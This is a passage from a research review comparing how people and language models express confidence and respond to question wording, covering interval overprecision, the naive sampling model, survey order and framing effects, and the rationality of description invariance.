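In a second experiment, 97 students were told that X% of the answers given with X% confidence should be right. The two formats still produced different results. Afterwards, 67 of the students estimated that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong. Most explained that they had been certain of each one, but knew that a few would be wrong and couldn't tell which. Taken literally, these judgments are inconsistent, since someone who is 100% certain of every answer should expect no mistakes. The students may have used "100%" to mean "as sure as I ever am".

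The disagreement shrank when students estimated their scores more often. On general knowledge, it was 18.9 percentage points for students who gave an estimate after every 50 questions and 6.9 points for those who gave one after every two. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people can still remember their confidence in the last two answers and use it in their estimate.

### Intervals that are too narrow

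People do much worse when asked for intervals. Moore and Healy cite Klayman and colleagues (1999) and Soll and Klayman (2004) for the finding that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. They call this kind of overconfidence overprecision. Random variation in the widths explains a little of it, because making an interval too narrow usually loses more hits than making it too wide by the same amount gains. But most of the problem is that the intervals are too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

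Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) called such differences format dependence. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) summarise this research in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. Overconfidence is close to zero when people choose between two answers and rate their confidence in the choice, and slight when they rate the probability that a statement is true from 0% to 100%. It is extreme when they give intervals meant to contain the true value. Even intervals that people are 100% certain about often contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

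To compare the formats more directly, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students judged the probability that each interval contained the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, reliably less than the students who had produced the intervals. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became more overconfident. The people and the countries were the same, so a difference in knowledge can't easily explain the change.

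*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which judging the same intervals almost eliminated overconfidence. Haran's dissertation presents another method that avoids asking people to choose endpoints. People see the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and give a probability for each one. This reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it.

### The naive sampling model

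Juslin, Winman and Hansson explain the difference between producing and judging intervals in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). In their model, people recall a small sample of similar cases and describe it accurately, but wrongly assume that the whole population looks like the sample. Unlike the Bayesian sampler, a naive sampler does not correct for having recalled only a few cases.

Suppose someone must give a 100% interval for the population of Burma. They recall four other Asian countries, with 5, 20, 50 and 100 million people, and answer "between 5 and 100 million". If Burma and the four remembered countries are all random draws from the same population, Burma is equally likely to be the smallest of the five, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest, so the interval contains it with probability 3/5,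 or 60%. For n remembered values, the probability is

(n − 1) / (n + 1).

| Values remembered | Chance that their range contains a new value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 19 | 90% |

A person would therefore have to recall 19 countries before the range of their populations was an honest 90% interval.

Suppose someone else has to judge the probability that Burma's population is between 5 and 100 million. They recall four countries of their own, find that three fall in this range, and answer 75%. Another judge might answer 50%. These answers vary a lot, but they are right on average, because the proportion in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the proportion in the population. Across many intervals made from four remembered values, the judges' average answer will be 60%, which is also how often the intervals contain the truth. The people who produced the intervals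 knew just as much as the judges, but they claimed 100%.

Narrower intervals have the same problem. Four sampled values lie closer to their own average than to the population's, so their variance is on average only three quarters of the population's. The sample's average may also differ from the population's. Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% interval based on four values would contain 39% of a bell-shaped population if it were centred correctly, but contains about 34% once they allow for error in its centre.

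The model predicts almost no overconfidence for judges, so it doesn't fully explain the 10 points in the experiment. Hansson and colleagues suggest that different people may recall some of the same countries. If a judge recalled exactly the four countries someone else had used to make an interval, all four would fall inside it and the judge would also say 100%.

### Narrow on purpose?

People may instead give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is a safe answer about Burma, but it isn't useful. On this view, people know their intervals are riskier than the instructions allow. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a result from Teigen and Jørgensen that fits this view. People who had given 90% intervals later estimated that far fewer of them, for example 50%, contained the right answer.

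But a naive sampler could do the same by recalling new cases when looking back at the intervals. The experiments with judges don't separate the explanations either. Someone who only judges an interval has no reason to make it informative, so both explanations predict better calibration.

Research on memory gives better evidence. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) compared a model in which people draw a small sample when asked, limited by short-term memory, with one in which they have already stored the whole distribution. The small-sample model fitted people's guesses better in four experiments. Participants sometimes guessed a value even though, when asked about it, they knew it was the least likely. A small sample can easily contain an unusual value, but a wish to be informative doesn't explain such a guess. These were single guesses rather than intervals, though, so people might also narrow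 their intervals on purpose.

A commenter on *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most interval studies don't give people an incentive to report honest intervals. One scoring rule that does sets a penalty equal to the interval's width, plus 20 times the distance to the true value if it falls outside. Raising the upper end by one unit then adds 1 to the penalty for width, but reduces the expected penalty for missing by 20 times the probability that the truth lies above that end. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the interval leaves a 5% chance that the truth lies above it and a 5% chance that it lies below. People who had knowingly given narrow intervals should widen them under this rule, whereas naive samplers would see no need to.

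### Several measures of a model's confidence

Kim and Kang's experiment is the closest counterpart for language models to having judges rate someone else's intervals, because it kept the answers fixed and changed only the prompt. It covered 20 pairings of a model with a question set, each set containing 734 to 1,155 questions. In 18 pairings, the average token probability after the bare question was lower than the share of right answers, so the model looked underconfident. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was higher than that share in all 20, so the model looked overconfident about the same answers.

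"Underconfident" may be the wrong word here, because a token probability applies to one exact wording. A model that is confident about who directed *Fight Club* may split its probability between "David Fincher" and "Fincher". This objection doesn't apply to stated confidence, but stated confidence also depended on the answer's wording. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models' stated confidence in a correct answer was 11 points higher for the benchmark's standard form than for another accepted form. It was only about 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

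Whether stated confidence or token probability was better at telling right answers from wrong ones also depended on the prompt. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Token probability was higher for the right answer 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better method changed with the prompt by more than sampling error could explain. When the models chose from listed options, the better method never changed.

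*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured internal confidence as the token probability of the chosen option relative to the others. Across questions, the two measures had an average correlation of only 0.135, partly because models often gave nearly every answer a high score, as Ghosh and colleagues' small models did.

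Zhang and colleagues also added remarks to the prompts of three of these models. Praise raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised confidence, to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised it to 8.65. If the models had treated the remarks as evidence about their ability, criticism should have lowered their confidence.

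Most of these models are small or old. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer ones, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. The table shows calibration error in percentage points, where lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

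| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated together with the answer | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Stated later, about the finished answer | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 6.4 | 14.4 |

DeepSeek got 91% of the questions right, but its average confidence was 78% when it rated its finished answers, so it was underconfident by 13 points. It was close to calibrated when it stated its confidence with the answer. The smaller differences in the table could be chance, since each group contains only about ten answers and the models made nine and eight mistakes.

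Meyer and colleagues then asked about the same finished answers in two more ways. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who checks only answers below 80% would check those answers under one wording but not another.

Grading also affects how overconfident a model appears. An automatic check marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's as wrong, and a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts any reply without a readable answer and confidence score as a wrong answer given with full confidence. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it makes a model that often ignores the requested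 format look more overconfident.

### A common source behind the formats

Measures of confidence that disagree can still draw on the same information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 four-option questions. They measured the token probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, asked the model to pick one of ten confidence levels from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then asked the same questions again and let the models decline to answer.

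Both measures helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal activity just before the answer carried more information about confidence than either measure did. When the researchers shifted Gemma's activity towards the pattern typical of high confidence, it declined less often. These results are evidence that the model has internal information about its confidence that affects its behaviour, and that each format captures only part of this information. Kumaran and colleagues think the information has several dimensions, so it may not be a single credence.

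"Overconfident" can therefore describe a respondent together with a format. The students in the interval experiment were more overconfident when they produced intervals than when they judged them, and DeepSeek's underconfidence appeared when it rated finished answers. Neither result rules out stable knowledge behind the answers. In people, the naive sampling model explains how the same knowledge can lead to different levels of overconfidence in the two interval tasks, and it predicts how large the difference should be. None of these experiments on models asked for intervals or offered a comparable theory for predicting a model's confidence in one format from its confidence in another.

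## Do language models react to question wording as people do?

Survey researchers know many ways to change people's answers, and computer scientists have tried quite a few of them on language models. A model could be as unstable as people but change its answers in different directions, or it could have the same leanings as people, but more strongly or weakly. If models are at least as stable as people, that supports the reply from human inconsistency. If their answers move in the same directions as people's, the causes may be similar, or the models may have learned the leanings from human-written text. Most of the experiments concern opinions or labelling texts, and very few measure confidence in a fact.

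### Early tests with survey questions

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, including some from the Llama 2 series, with known survey manipulations, such as reversing the order of the options or adding a "don't know" option. They also made harmless changes, such as typing errors, that barely affect people's answers. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models' answers to 2,578 pairs of questions generally did not follow the human patterns. Training on human ratings made models less sensitive to the survey manipulations but more sensitive to the harmless changes.

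Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that a letter could matter more than the answer next to it. They gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey about people's households, health insurance, work and income. Each prompt labelled the options A, B and so on, and the researchers compared the token probabilities of the letters. They also shuffled the options, so that each answer appeared equally often under each letter. With k options, a model that has no preference for a letter should then choose A with probability 1/k. The pull towards A is therefore

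P(the model chooses A) − 1/k.

A model that always picks A from two options scores 0.5. Every model substantially favoured A, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. People who read a printed list also tend to favour the first option, but the models favoured the letter A even when the researchers moved it elsewhere in the list.

Averaging over every order of the answer options cancels a model's bias toward particular positions. For models trained only to predict text, this left nearly even splits between the options, whatever the question was. In the real survey, about half of respondents are women, but most respondents answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. These models answered both questions in much the same way. It isn't obvious what a good answer would be, since a model has no sex and the prompts described no respondent. Still, the result shows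 that averaging can remove a bias and leave answers that barely depend on the question. Answers from models with further training varied more from one question to another.

### Yes, no and the last option

Krosnick estimates that people's tendency to agree with statements has an effect of about 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using about 38,000 question variations on legal texts in English, German and Polish. One wording asked what kind of clause a text was and offered "valid" and "void" as answers. Others were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Unlike most survey questions, these have right answers.

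Rewording the English questions to ask for yes or no instead of a choice between two named options made the models choose the second option 31% to 203% more often. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option for 2,129 of 3,394 texts but answered "yes" to the equivalent question for only 1,249. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

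The counts for the "disagree" question don't fit this conclusion well. A "no" to that question means the first option, so a consistent GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly is more informative. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, so its "yes" answers should total 3,394.

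| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Difference from 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +682 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −59 |

Four of the five models must have said "yes" to both questions for at least 20% to 30% of the texts. A tendency to agree would produce this pattern, but so could mishandling the word "disagree". GPT-4o's total was almost exactly right, but errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that current models still lean strongly, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". This is a problem for anyone who infers a model's credence from the token probability of "Yes".

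Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, made ten kinds of change to questions from the World Values Survey. In more than 167,000 simulated interviews, all nine models favoured the last answer option. Kang cites a version with 18 models and 334,800 interviews, in which almost all the models did.

Despite the paper's title, this bias towards the last options is not clearly human-like, because people show it mainly when they hear the options read aloud, whereas a model receives them as text. The larger models were generally steadier, which agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. But paraphrasing still changed the answers of every model that Rupprecht and colleagues tested.

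Models resemble people more closely in personality tests. People often describe themselves in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* compared prompts containing one personality question with prompts containing ten, which presumably made it more obvious that the questions were a test. GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 all showed the bias, and larger and newer models showed more of it.

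### The same instructions for people and models

Comparing models with old surveys leaves many differences uncontrolled. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, therefore gave people and models the same altered instructions. The two tasks were rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had a standard instruction and nine altered versions. Ten Americans judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five open models, all small or old by current standards, answered 100 times per text and version at a temperature of 0.6.

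The researchers measured how much each altered version shifted the distribution of answers to a text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

People's higher divergence of 0.32 is probably mostly chance, because two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even if their instructions are identical. When the researchers only added the word "or" to the list of labels, people's divergence was still 0.31 for one task and 0.32 for the other, while the models averaged 0.06 and 0.03. The variation in divergence between versions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so wording seems to have affected the models more. The real gap may be smaller, because noise in the human data hides modest effects of wording.

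Li and colleagues then tested which versions changed people's answers more than chance would explain. The table shows these results next to the average divergence of the five models.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: people affected? | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people affected? | Emotion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" added to the list | No | 0.06 | No | 0.03 |
| Labels in another order | Yes | 0.27 | No | 0.21 |
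| Typing error in a label | No | 0.23 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Labels in capitals | No | 0.25 | No | 0.15 |
| Different labels | Yes (two versions) | 0.33, 0.47 | Yes | 0.42 |
| Confidence score requested | Yes | 0.35 | No | 0.16 |
| Request to be careful | No | 0.09 | Yes | 0.07 |

Changing the answer labels had the clearest effect on people and a large effect on models. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can give their old answer if it is no longer on the list. Definitions of the task and its labels also affected both groups when they rated offensiveness. Capital letters changed the models' answers but had no reliable effect on people. A request to be careful affected people but hardly changed the models' answers.

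Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and reordered labels. The evidence is mixed, because each change affected people in one of the two tasks. Some of the human effects may be false positives, however. In 18 tests at the 5% significance level, chance alone should produce about one false positive, and the tests treated all answers as independent although each person judged about 20 texts.

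The request for a confidence score matters most for research on credences because it changed the offensiveness ratings that people and models gave. A researcher who adds such a request may therefore be measuring confidence in an answer the person or model would not otherwise have given.

### Two orders of a housing survey

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of question order on people and models. In an American survey, 843 people rated their support for affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile from it, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some were asked about the nearby project first and others about the distant one. Eight open models answered the same questions, with prompts that gave a respondent's political party and whether they owned or rented their home.

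People were less supportive of the nearby project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for owners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, with 0.242, but the match depended on averaging the two orders. The model's difference between owners and renters was 0.367 points smaller when the nearby project came first. Half of its sessions used each order, so the average implies a difference of about 0.06 when the nearby project came first, which is close to none, and about 0.43 when it came second, which is larger than the difference among people.

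Among people, order changed the difference by only 0.036 points, which chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.169 to 0.235, is consistent with a moderate order effect but not with one as large as Qwen's. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether Qwen was more sensitive to order than people were. Order also reliably changed this difference in three of the other models.

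### A poll of one respondent

Many of these studies treat a model's repeated answers, or its token probabilities, as if they came from a group of people. Cai and colleagues found that Qwen's answers within a typical group, such as Republican renters, had only about a tenth of the variance of real people's answers. Phi-4's and Gemma 3's answers did not vary within at least half of the groups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated samples also matched human averages but varied too little.

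Kang examined this problem while testing whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, satisfies the QQ equality. The equality requires the answers to two questions to differ from each other equally often, whichever question comes first. Of the 18 question pairs in the test, ten came from old surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed, and five were new.

Kang asked the model the first question and recorded the probabilities of its two possible answers. Kang then made two copies of the conversation, wrote a different answer into each as the model's own reply, and asked the second question in both. If "yes" to the first question has probability 0.6, and "no" to the second has probability 0.1 after that "yes", the probability of "yes" followed by "no" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Kang repeated the steps with the questions reversed to get the probabilities for the other order. For the 13 question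 pairs whose answers were labelled A and B, Kang ran the test twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the results.

Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent made little difference, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated.

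A poll can find that half the public says "yes" even when every respondent is certain. A language model's token probabilities describe how one model would reply to one prompt, so they are more like a single respondent's inclination than a poll result. Running the model again draws another reply from the same probabilities but does not add a respondent with a different background or view. Kang suggests that a mixture of personas or models could provide such differences, though researchers would still have to justify the mixture.

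Saturation also makes it hard to compare the size of order effects. A token probability p between two answers can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the difference between the scores the model gives them. Suppose that an earlier question lowers x by 2. If x was 1, the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 27%. If x was 7, it falls from 99.9% to 99.3%, which a researcher would hardly notice. A stronger influence can turn a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no", a change of almost 100 points. In a poll, the same influence would sway some people and not others, and so produce a moderate change such as Clinton's seven points. Depending on where it starts, a model can therefore look much steadier than the public or much less steady.

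The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but the five where it held are not much more informative. In one of them, it held because the model always gave the same answer to both questions. Order still had a large effect, since the model said "yes" to both with a probability of 39% in one order and 0% in the other.

The assignment of letters to answers also mattered. For 4 of the 13 pairs tested with both assignments, the equality held under one and failed under the other. In a pair from a 1997 survey, changing the order lowered the probability of different answers by 92 percentage points with one assignment and raised it by 56 points with the other. Other models may be less certain than this small one, but researchers would need to check that before comparing token probabilities with poll percentages.

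### Chance, small edits and a change of narrator

To measure the effect of wording, researchers also need to know how often a model changes its answer by chance. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both. They used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to give a verdict.

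The researchers ran each original story three times and took the most common verdict. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the stories. Small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Other rewrites changed the viewpoint, retelling the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

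| Model | Three identical runs disagreed | Verdict changed after small edits | Verdict changed after a new viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits changed verdicts about as often as chance did. But three runs have more opportunities to disagree than a single new verdict has to differ from the usual one. If there are two possible verdicts and a model departs from its usual one with probability e, three runs disagree with probability

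1 − e³ − (1 − e)³ = 3e(1 − e).

With e = 2%, this is 5.9%, about three times the rate at which a single new verdict would differ. The ratio is smaller for closely balanced cases, but chance should still change verdicts at only about one third to two thirds of the rate in the first column. For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6%, well below the 7.3% of verdicts that changed after small edits. Small edits therefore seem to have had a modest effect on GPT-4.1, and probably on Claude, while chance could explain DeepSeek's result.

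Chance can't explain the 24.3% for viewpoint, though some of these changes may be reasonable. A reader might well trust a neutral account more than one from a person defending their own conduct. The rewritten stories also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the narrator wasn't the only change. No people judged the rewritten stories, so we can't tell from this experiment whether models are more sensitive to viewpoint than people are.

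The models changed their verdicts mostly in ambiguous cases. Across all the rewritten versions, including attempts at persuasion, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Stories that got different verdicts in repeated runs were also more likely to get a new verdict after rewriting. Zaller and Feldman's theory similarly predicts that people who have reasons on both sides will change their answers more often.

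Changes to the procedure also had large effects. Developers can put instructions in a system message, which is separate from the user's message. Moving the same instructions there changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on 100 original stories. The sample had equal numbers of stories for each of four verdicts, so it contained more ambiguous cases than the full set, but chance is unlikely to explain most of an effect this large. Surveys have no obvious counterpart to a system message.

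Language models can also be asked for reasons before they answer, as Zaller and Feldman's interviewers asked people. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict, between 13% and 30% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. In the housing experiment, asking for reasons first changed 21% to 35% of three models' choices. Asking for them afterwards changed 1% of Gemma 3's choices and 4% of Qwen's, but 21% of Phi-4's.

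Comparisons between simulated groups can survive many of these changes. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varied the model, persona, framing and other settings for three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the same direction in 95% of the combinations for two questions and 83% for the third. Stark and colleagues similarly found that question order hardly affected how countries ranked when people answered. But on the better-posed election questions, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real voters.

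## Is it a mistake to answer differently when a question is reworded?

A framing effect can be large without being an error, because how often people judge equivalent descriptions differently doesn't determine whether they ought to judge them alike. Psychologists have usually treated framing effects as errors because they violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgment.

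### A certain loss

The best argument for description invariance in judgments of probability is that someone who gives one event two probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that a trial will not end in a guilty verdict, and a 50% chance that it will end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". If a trial can end only in a guilty verdict, a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, these descriptions refer to the same event. Suppose the person will also buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, at whatever price matches their probability. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on the first description from them for $40 and sell them a ticket on the second for $50. Both tickets pay out in the same cases, so the person loses $10 however the trial ends.

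| Result | Ticket the person sold | Ticket the person bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | +$40 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Not guilty or hung jury | $40 − $100 = −$60 | $100 − $50 = +$50 | −$10 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two probabilities are p and q, the certain loss is $100 times the difference between them.

The person loses whether or not they realise that the descriptions are equivalent, but how much we can fault them depends on whether they do. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens can sensibly think Twain more likely than Clemens to have been born in Missouri. A bookmaker could profit from that only by knowing something the other person doesn't. The equivalence in the trial example takes only a moment's thought to see, so missing it looks more like carelessness. Someone who sees it and still names both prices is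 harder to defend, because they are asking $40 for a ticket and paying $50 for another they know is just as good.

The argument also assumes that people will buy and sell at a single price. A cautious person might pay at most $35 for either ticket and sell either for no less than $55, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from them. If a researcher insisted on one number, the person might say 40% on one occasion and 50% on another, even though their buying and selling prices never changed.

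In most framing experiments, each participant sees only one wording, so nobody answers both versions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, accept that two choices can be harmful in combination even if each is harmless alone. They cite a case from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which most people prefer a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also prefer a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such carefully matched pairs often arise outside the laboratory.

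### What a choice of wording reveals

The main defence of framing effects is that people don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that speakers are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full earlier than if it was empty. They asked other participants to imagine someone describing a glass after its water level had changed. Those who read "half empty" were more likely than those who read "half full" to infer that the glass had been full. "Half empty" was a stronger clue than "half full", as it should be, because people usually describe containers by how full they are.

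In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from informational equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are informationally equivalent only if a speaker's choice between them also reveals nothing relevant to the judgment. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are logically equivalent, but a doctor may be more likely to mention survival when the treatment saves more people than usual.

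In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and the others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice so that the rarer colour came up often. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of people described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour, but only 36% did so if black was the common one.

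These figures allow a worked example of what a listener should infer. Suppose someone knows that the result was three of each and thinks the two kinds of die equally likely. If the speaker mentions black, the probability that black was the rare colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If the speaker mentions white, the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two reports are logically equivalent, yet a sensible listener should draw quite different conclusions about the die from them. The number of black rolls is the same in both reports.

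Listeners do pick up such clues. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked part of the table. Although both cups now held the same amount, people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. Their answers to later questions suggested that they hadn't guessed the task's purpose.

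Word choice can also work as a recommendation. In an earlier study by other researchers, people gave a research team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie had participants read that a team was either brilliant or hopeless, then describe it. Participants were much more likely to mention successes when describing the brilliant team, even though both teams had the same success rate.

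None of this shows that inferences cause framing effects. Another explanation, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe as common, is that a word like "lean" makes beef sound better simply because it has pleasant associations. Leong and colleagues tested the role of inference in 2017 with a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People valued the player more after reading "made". A second group read the same wordings and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Their estimates tended to be lower after "made". A third group read both percentages, so that the description had no slant, and also saw an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more if that person had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect. Basketball experts, who presumably knew how well players usually shoot, showed a much smaller effect,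 but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

However, experimenters usually assign the wordings at random, and a participant who knew this should learn nothing from "made" or "missed". Most participants have no reason to suspect it, so their inference is reasonable even though it is wrong in the experiment. But once they have heard both wordings, they have whatever information the wordings carry and should settle on a single probability.

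The defence is weaker for choices between risks. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option with this wording, but most prefer the gamble when the certain option is "400 people will die". In an experiment reported in *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred and let them choose how to describe both to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, so we can't tell from this result what a listener should infer when both options are described in the same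 terms, as they are in the original problem.

### Surveys as conversations

Respondents make similar inferences about the people who write questionnaires. Norbert Schwarz and others argue that people interpret survey questions by the norms of ordinary conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant and don't ask for the same thing twice. In the German experiment on success in life, a scale with negative numbers produced more favourable answers, which fits this account. According to Krosnick, people also sometimes assume that a typical person belongs in the middle of a scale, and place themselves near that point whatever its label.

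Earlier questions also affect interpretation. If an interviewer asks "How happy are you?" and then "How satisfied are you?", the respondent may assume the second question is about something else, since there would otherwise be no reason to ask it. A person who gives two different answers for this reason hasn't violated description invariance, because they took the questions to mean different things. Interpretation also affects accuracy. Krosnick cites an experiment by Schober and Conrad in which respondents' reports became substantially more accurate when interviewers were free to explain what the questions meant.

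*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) objects that even this account assumes respondents are only trying to report what they think. It applies the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising or insulting. On this view, respondents can use an answer to support their party, show that they are good citizens or make fun of the researcher. For example, after Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans told interviewers they had voted in person when official records showed they had voted by mail.

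Those voters may have remembered how they voted. If so, their beliefs were accurate and only their answers were wrong, so they were not being incoherent, but their answers are poor evidence of their credences. Other researchers think that partisans often answer sincerely, using whatever the question brings to mind. The speech-act account treats both kinds of answer as political behaviour worth studying. Political scientists therefore have good reason to keep both, but someone trying to measure a credence still needs to know which kind of answer they have.

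### Knowing it is the same thing

These replies apply to people who learn something from the wording or misunderstand its purpose. In *Against extensionality* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same outcome. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

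Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Truly cyclical preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are irrational because every option is worse than one of the others. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon avoids this irrationality because people have preferences between outcomes as they see them, and no single description captures every side of his situation.

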